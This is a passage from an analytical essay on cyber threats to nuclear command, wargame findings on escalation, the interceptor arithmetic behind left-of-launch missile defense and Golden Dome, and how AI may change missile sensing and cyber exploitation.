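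That would be a wormhole by Hersman's definition, and it is the strongest support for her idea in any of these games. But the cause would be an attacker's confidence, with no role for disinformation. Teams also had no live opponent, so Schneider and colleagues could not observe the decisive moment, when a cabinet reacts to an actual attack on its nuclear command.

The nuclear use they did observe came after an open invasion, which is closer to the ordinary climb up Kahn's ladder. *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability* (Keay and Peters, 2026) reports a similar route from an October 2025 exercise at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative Washington think tank, where limited nuclear war could emerge from intense conventional fighting between the United States and China over Taiwan.

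### Hubs, rings and confidence

Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, looks to the structure of nuclear networks to explain what makes an attacker confident. She distinguishes three ways nuclear weapons might be used. Deliberate use is part of a government's strategy, such as a plan to avoid losing a conventional war. Inadvertent use is also a decision, but it grows out of a conventional war in a way neither side intended, for example when a government mistakes the bombing of a radar for the start of a nuclear attack. Accidental use happens without any decision by the state, perhaps because a safety device fails or someone misunderstands an order.

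She then borrows from percolation theory, which studies how much of a network can fail before the rest stops working. Suppose an army uses ten lines to connect ten command posts only to a central hub. A message between any two posts takes two steps, but if the hub fails, all ten posts lose contact. If the army instead joins the posts in a ring with no hub, it still needs ten lines, and any one post can fail without cutting off the other nine from each other. But a message may now take five steps, and someone could intercept or alter it at each post along the way.

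Schneider expects the risk of deliberate use to be highest where a few large hubs serve nuclear forces alone, because an enemy who finds a hub knows what to attack and what the attack will achieve. If the hubs also serve conventional forces, the main risk is inadvertent use. A dense network of small posts that serves both kinds of forces is harder to disable, but its complexity makes accidents more likely. A dense network kept separate from conventional forces is the most resilient option and the most expensive.

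This is another reason to doubt disentanglement as a solution. A government that separated its nuclear network cheaply might end up with a few obvious hubs, which would make a disarming cyberattack more attractive. Some centralization is unavoidable, however, because governments limit the number of nuclear command posts partly to stop a rogue officer from launching. Schneider thinks these posts are the hardest cyber targets to reach and the most dangerous to lose. Her argument consists of hypotheses drawn from network theory and public descriptions of nuclear systems, and she has not measured how any real network would fail.

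### AI in sensing and warning

The United States once depended on a few satellites to warn of a missile launch. Many more sensors now contribute, and machine learning can make warning more reliable by combining their data and discarding faulty readings, so losing one sensor matters less than it did. But many of the sensors also serve conventional forces, and the data flow into a small number of processing centers, which AI can make much more valuable to an attacker.

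Shutting down such a center would be difficult and probably temporary. Schneider worries more about an intruder who leaves it running and alters the data. In an interview for Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability*, she recalled her first job as a lieutenant in South Korea in the early 2000s, watching a screen for signs of a North Korean attack. When an alarming track appeared, a more experienced colleague could explain that certain sensors tended to malfunction at that time of day, so she could distrust that reading and still believe the others. With so many sensors today, she thinks she would have to believe all of the data or none of it.

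This resembles Hersman's "front-door" attack, which targets the people who rely on a command system. It could plausibly make a crisis escalate suddenly, but so far people have tended to be very cautious about nuclear false alarms. The CSIS players may have been too relaxed about AI analysis. They approved it eight times out of nine, the highest rate for any tool in the table, although some groups insisted on testing it before a crisis. It probably looked safe because it doesn't enter anyone's airspace.

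Schneider seems undecided about whether accidental use or deliberate escalation is the greater danger. Her article concludes that attacks on data, which could lead to accidental use, are the most dangerous and most likely kind. In the Texas National Security Review interview, she said that wars have rarely begun by accident or inadvertently, and that she was increasingly convinced that certainty about an enemy's weak points leads to deliberate escalation. Her wargames fit the view she gave in the interview better.

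### What players can't tell us

Decisions in a wargame don't kill anyone, and it is hard to know which way this biases the results. Players may be bolder because their mistakes do no harm, or more careful because they know that others are judging them. One of Schneider's players reported being "overruled and impeached" by teammates for wanting to use nuclear weapons. That is a good sign that the players were engaged, but it is weak evidence of how a real cabinet would act under attack.

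Real leaders are also mostly absent. Students and entry-level professionals made up 18 percent of Schneider's players. The National Academies reported that several US agency representatives wanted more senior officials to join exercises on nuclear war and nuclear terrorism. Even a deputy secretary playing the president is guessing at what the president would do.

Secrecy also limits what the games can show. Hersman and colleagues acknowledge that their CSIS study used only public sources. Some of the tools may work better than those sources suggest. Schneider's team deliberately made its invented exploit more powerful than a real one is likely to be. A cabinet with classified briefings might trust its hackers less than the players did, or might have better grounds for the confidence that looked misplaced in the game.

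The method can also change the result. *Evidence of the unthinkable* compares a survey experiment with a wargame on nuclear weapons tailored for particular uses. Such weapons appeared to make escalation more likely in the survey, but the effect was smaller in the wargame. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for many more experimental games on AI in nuclear crises, which would at least show which results hold when the design changes.

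More games still wouldn't show how often wormholes occur. Nine percent of Schneider's teams used nuclear weapons, but she and her colleagues had written the scenario to put players on the brink of nuclear war. Estimating the real-world risk from that figure would require knowing how often states reach such a point and how often one of them has a working exploit. The comparison between her groups is more reliable than the 9 percent because every group played under the same artificial conditions.

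## The case for acting before launch and after it

Most of Schneider's players who had a way to block enemy launches used it once the neighbor invaded. The American military became interested in stopping missiles before launch because interceptors were expensive and the few units that could fire them were overworked.

In November 2014, Admiral Jonathan Greenert of the Navy and General Raymond Odierno of the Army sent Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel a memo asking for "left-of-launch" methods. It became known as the "eight-star memo" because each man had four stars. They wrote that enemy missiles were outpacing American defenses and that regional commanders wanted more protection than the two services could supply. They called the existing strategy "unsustainable", according to USNI News (2015), which obtained the memo.

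Admiral Bill Gortney, who had taken part in the talks behind the memo, explained the memo to a House subcommittee in March 2015. He said that shooting down one rocket with another was very expensive and strained the ships and batteries involved. Commanders had asked for about 44 missile defense ships a year from 2012 to 2014, and for 77 for 2016. Gortney wanted to deter launches first, then stop missiles on their launchers by physical or other means, and then shoot at any that got into the air.

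Hagel replied that a review had found the existing policy sound, and recommended updating a 2011 study, as Reuters reported in the Lincoln Daily News' *Pentagon plans hard look at missile* (2015). The shortage has persisted. In March 2026, Karako explained on a CSIS podcast how the conflict with Iran was depleting interceptor stockpiles.

### What pre-launch action can save

A hypothetical example shows how the memo's approach could help. An enemy has 20 missiles, and the defender fires two interceptors at each. Each interceptor has an independent 60 percent chance of hitting, so both miss 16 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4), and on average 3.2 missiles get through. If the defender can disable ten missiles before launch, it needs 20 interceptors instead of 40, and on average 1.6 missiles get through.

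That saving might tempt planners to buy only 20 interceptors. The table shows what happens if pre-launch action then does worse than they hoped and they spread their interceptors as evenly as possible:

| Interceptors bought | Missiles disabled before launch | Average number that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 5 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 0 | 8 |

With 20 interceptors, the defender must disable at least eight missiles to do as well as 40 interceptors would do alone. Bombers hunting for launch trucks will probably find some and miss others. Malicious code might stop every missile of one type, or none of them if the enemy has changed its software. The last row therefore shows a realistic result for a cyber operation.

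The averages also hide a problem with nuclear warheads. Even in the table's best case, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one missile gets through. No government would accept those odds for a city under nuclear attack, though a commander might accept them for an air base under conventional attack.

Karako was wary of this kind of gamble, writing in a 2017 collection with colleagues that a strategy for air and missile defense "cannot and should not depend upon a left-of-launch solution". The Joint Staff, which advises the Pentagon's top general, had called destroying missiles before launch the best missile defense strategy, and Karako thought this might be an oversimplification. He also saw no guarantee that the necessary surveillance and strike forces would cost less than extra interceptors. The table does not include the cost of those forces. General Martin Dempsey, who supported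 a larger role for offensive action when he chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had also warned that such action "cannot assure complete negation" of the threat.

### Why strikes and interceptions remain separate

Green starts from the same limits and concludes that the military should combine strikes and missile defenses more closely. In a September 2020 commentary for C4ISRNET, a defense news site, he wrote that defenses can't protect forever, while strikes depend on very precise targeting and may not stop the first waves of an attack. He wanted American forces to be able to destroy a launcher and its missile in the same engagement.

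Suppose a truck fires a missile at an air base. The radar that guides the interceptor can also trace the missile's path back to the launch point, and the truck may need several minutes to pack up and leave. A nearby aircraft could hit the truck before it fetches another missile. But the interceptor crew and the pilot usually belong to units with different chains of command, and their computer networks often can't communicate. By the time the location has gone up one chain and down the other, the truck may have left.

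The technology was still immature when Green wrote. The Army was testing a network called IBCS, which lets any connected radar guide any connected interceptor. But Breaking Defense reported that IBCS was years away from linking all of the Army's defensive systems, and the Navy's Aegis system had only recently gained an offensive anti-ship missile. Organization was as much of a problem. Green noted that the Army's long-range weapons and missile defense teams worked in the same building, yet plans to integrate their weapons remained distant.

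The legal authorities for offense and defense are harder to merge than the software. A defensive battery operates under strict rules so that it doesn't shoot down an airliner or a friendly aircraft. A strike on a launcher is an attack on another country's forces and can easily escalate a conflict. Green suggested integrating offensive and defensive forces in lower-level units that share a command system, though he expected full integration at that level to be difficult. Faster decisions would help in the kind of war that former deputy defense secretary Bob Work feared, in which the two sides might exchange hundreds of missiles within hours.

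The separation can also be a safeguard, though Green treats it mainly as an obstacle. If the truck belongs to a nuclear-armed state, the slow process of seeking approval up the chain of command gives a senior official a chance to ask what kind of missile it carries and to call off the strike. Integrated networks could keep this check if they shared information but left the decision to strike with senior commanders. Giving both decisions to the same local officer would remove the check.

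### Interceptors as an alternative to striking first

Interceptors may also help keep a crisis from becoming a war. Karako (2017), in *Missile Defense and the Nuclear Posture Review*, argued that a government with some defense against a missile feels less pressure to destroy it on the ground and has more time for diplomacy. In 2006, as North Korea prepared to launch its long-range Taepodong-2 missile, former defense secretary William Perry and his former colleague Ashton Carter publicly urged the United States to destroy it before launch. Karako thinks the few interceptors the United States had by then gave President George W. Bush an alternative to striking first.

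His second example is the destroyer USS Mason, which came under attack off Yemen in October 2016, reportedly from at least two anti-ship cruise missiles. The ship used its defenses and was unharmed. The United States took time to assess what had happened and limited its response to a cruise missile strike. Karako argues that if the missiles had killed American sailors, the United States could have been drawn further into the war.

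The Mason is the better example because the defenders faced an actual attack. But it shows restraint toward an enemy without nuclear weapons, and the United States still retaliated. In the Korean case, Bush never had to rely on an interceptor. Perry and Carter were also out of office, so their article doesn't show how close he came to ordering a strike.

Karako's argument also raises a problem for relying on pre-launch action. In the invented example, a government with 40 interceptors can wait for the enemy to fire and expect about three missiles to arrive. With 20 interceptors it must expect eight, so it has a much stronger reason to attack first. Karako's insistence on keeping enough interceptors therefore matters for preventing war as well as fighting one. Pre-launch weapons give a government another option when they supplement a full defense, but they increase the pressure to strike early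 if they replace some of its interceptors.

### The objection to hacking missiles

An interceptor can sit idle until an enemy fires, but a cyberattack on a missile usually requires breaking into the enemy's network long beforehand and staying hidden there. Futter (2016), in *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats*, argued that this would change missile defense from protection into preemption. He also pointed out that other governments can count interceptors but not cyber weapons. If the United States built a tool to stop North Korean missiles, it could not prove to Russia or China that it had no similar tool for theirs.

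Futter thought it highly unlikely that the United States would want to disarm Russia or China by hacking, but he expected both countries to plan for the possibility. Russia might keep more of its missiles on high alert. China, which had a much smaller arsenal, might enlarge it and reconsider its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Other states would probably develop similar cyber weapons and might use them against American nuclear forces.

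The United States has reportedly tried such methods. In March and April 2017 The New York Times described American cyber efforts to compromise North Korean missiles before launch, according to Brookings (2018). Lewis and Unal (2019), in *The Destabilizing Danger of Cyberattacks on Missile Systems*, mention claims that hacking caused a North Korean test to fail in 2012, and reports of American cyberattacks on Iranian weapons in 2019. They consider it unclear whether the operations against North Korea worked or were mostly a bluff. A country whose missile fails may never learn whether the cause was a design flaw, an ordinary fault or an attack. Lewis and Unal fear that a government that has lost confidence in its missiles may use them in a conflict before it loses them.

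This reasoning works better for bombs than for malware. A government that expects an air raid can save its missiles from destruction by firing them first. But if malicious code is already set to block any launch, firing early gains nothing, because the missiles will fail whenever the crew tries to use them. Early firing helps only if the attacker still has to activate the code or get it into the system. Doubt about whether the missiles will work may affect the size of an attack more than its timing. A commander who wants five missiles to work, and thinks half will fail, will launch ten.

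Secrecy creates another danger. Good Authority's *The U.S. wants to stop North Korean missiles before they launch*, a political science commentary, warned that hidden cyber tools could be especially risky in tense standoffs. Washington couldn't reveal such a tool without giving North Korea the chance to repair the weakness. But if the tool stayed secret, North Korea would bargain as though its missiles worked and the United States as though they didn't, so each might expect the other to back down. A visible battery of interceptors creates less of this misunderstanding.

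The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concluded that American cyber operations failed to halt North Korea's missile development but avoided escalation. That is useful evidence about sabotaging tests in peacetime, but it doesn't show how North Korea would react if its missiles failed during a war. Schneider's wargames better answer the fear of early firing, because teams that knew their nuclear command was vulnerable became more cautious. However, the same games support Futter's broader worry, because teams with a cyber weapon became more aggressive when they were confident in it.

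Another reply is that these critics imagine a wider target than the Missile Defense Project does. Neither Karako nor Green calls for a cyberattack on a country's nuclear command. But a country whose nuclear and conventional forces are entangled may not be able to see that distinction when it is attacked, and Futter mentions rumors that China's nuclear and conventional forces share parts of their command systems. The danger of misinterpreted warning that Acton describes could therefore arise here too. Hersman's article doesn't discuss left-of-launch by name, so applying her argument to missile defense is an inference.

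### How far the policy reaches

Waiting until a war has begun would answer part of the objection. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *2019 Missile Defense Review* describes plans to attack missiles before launch if deterrence and diplomacy failed and "conflict with a rogue state or within a region" followed. The Pentagon would continue to rely on deterrence against Russian and Chinese intercontinental missiles aimed at the American homeland.

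These limits still leave considerable room for action before launch. The Pentagon counted nuclear-armed North Korea among the rogue states, and North Korea has more reason than most to fear losing its missiles because its second-strike capability is doubtful. The Pentagon also reported that Congress had added more than $700 million for finding and destroying North Korea's mobile missiles and for other regional operations.

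Regional wars could also involve Russia or China. CSIS's *The 2019 Missile Defense Review* read the policy as covering attacks on regional missiles from any source, by physical and other means. Karako (2019), in *The Missile Defense Review*, agreed and described the targets as "nonstrategic" Russian and Chinese missiles, although he admitted that this distinction would be hard to make if the missiles were nuclear. Good Authority likewise argued that one country's preemptive defense can look to another like a first strike. The rule about waiting for war is also harder to apply to hackers than to bombers, because hackers may have to break in years before a war starts.

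Karako mainly complained that the Pentagon had done too little. He counted 76 references to integration in the review but found no concrete goals for achieving it. He welcomed the Pentagon's move away from describing missile defense as "purely defensive". This shift was more honest, but it also gave Russia and China a better reason to distrust American assurances.

President Trump removed the 2019 limits from the stated goal in January 2025, when he ordered the missile shield now called Golden Dome. The order, published in the Federal Register as *The Iron Dome for America* (2025), directed the defense secretary to plan for capabilities to defeat missile attacks "prior to launch and in the boost phase". The shield was meant to protect the country from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", which plainly includes Russia and China. Trump also promised to guarantee America's own second-strike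 capability. He didn't specify cyberattacks or say which missiles the United States might attack before launch, so the order doesn't establish that the United States plans to disable Russian or Chinese nuclear forces. But the order doesn't give either government the reassurance that the 2019 review offered.

General Michael Guetlein, who leads Golden Dome, has promoted "left of launch" and non-kinetic defenses, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance. Cost may push him further in that direction. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the system would cost $1.2 trillion, as the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* (2026) noted. The cost problem is much larger than the one the eight-star memo described, and so is the temptation to buy fewer interceptors.

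In November 2025, Karako and the arms control scholar Heather Williams joined a CSIS discussion titled *Golden Dome and Strategic Stability*, which brought together the two sides of the center's nuclear work. The moderator asked whether the shield was destabilizing, as Russia and China claim. At another CSIS event, *Golden Dome One Year In* (2026), Karako said the shield should supplement deterrence, not replace it. Melissa Dalton, a former senior defense official, thought it might even lead to talks with Russia and China.

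Dalton also noted that left-of-launch options depend on allies who provide bases and let American aircraft cross their territory, and she questioned whether a defense policy focused on the Western Hemisphere would preserve that access. At the same event, retired Lieutenant General Daniel Karbler wanted authority to fire delegated to the lowest possible level, citing a recent confusion over drones or balloons near El Paso, Texas. Such delegation makes sense for an object already over Texas but would be much more dangerous for a strike on a launcher in North Korea, which is a reason to keep the two kinds of authority separate even if the networks merge.

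### What AI changes

American officials and companies mostly discuss AI as a way to find missiles sooner. At an April 2026 space conference, Gurpartap Sandhoo of the Space Development Agency, which builds missile-tracking satellites, said that processing missile data rapidly would need AI combined with human intelligence and physics models (Werner, 2026, *Countering missile threats ‘left of launch’*). A Raytheon executive at the same conference expected cyber operations to be the key area of conflict before launch. Better data could help a commander tell a missile truck from a fuel truck, but it could also make a rival's mobile missiles easier to destroy, leaving the rival less confident that they would survive.

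AI models also became much better at exploiting software flaws in 2026. This could make an attack on a missile's computers easier to prepare and let more governments try one, which would make Futter's fear of imitation more pressing. But that doesn't mean AI can stop a missile from launching. A model attacking ordinary commercial software can often practice on a copy until something works, while a missile's launch computer may have no internet connection and may run software that outsiders have never seen. Futter also quotes General Robert Kehler, then head of US Strategic Command, suggesting that the age of American command systems might offer some protection against the latest hacking techniques.

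An attacker could get around some of these barriers by tampering with parts before delivery or by using an infected memory stick. AI could help write the code, but someone would still have to get it into the right machine and keep it there unnoticed. The attacker would also struggle to test it, since a full trial might reveal the weakness to the enemy. AI could therefore increase a government's confidence in its cyber weapons faster than it improves their reliability. A government that bought fewer interceptors because of that confidence could end up in the bottom row of the table.
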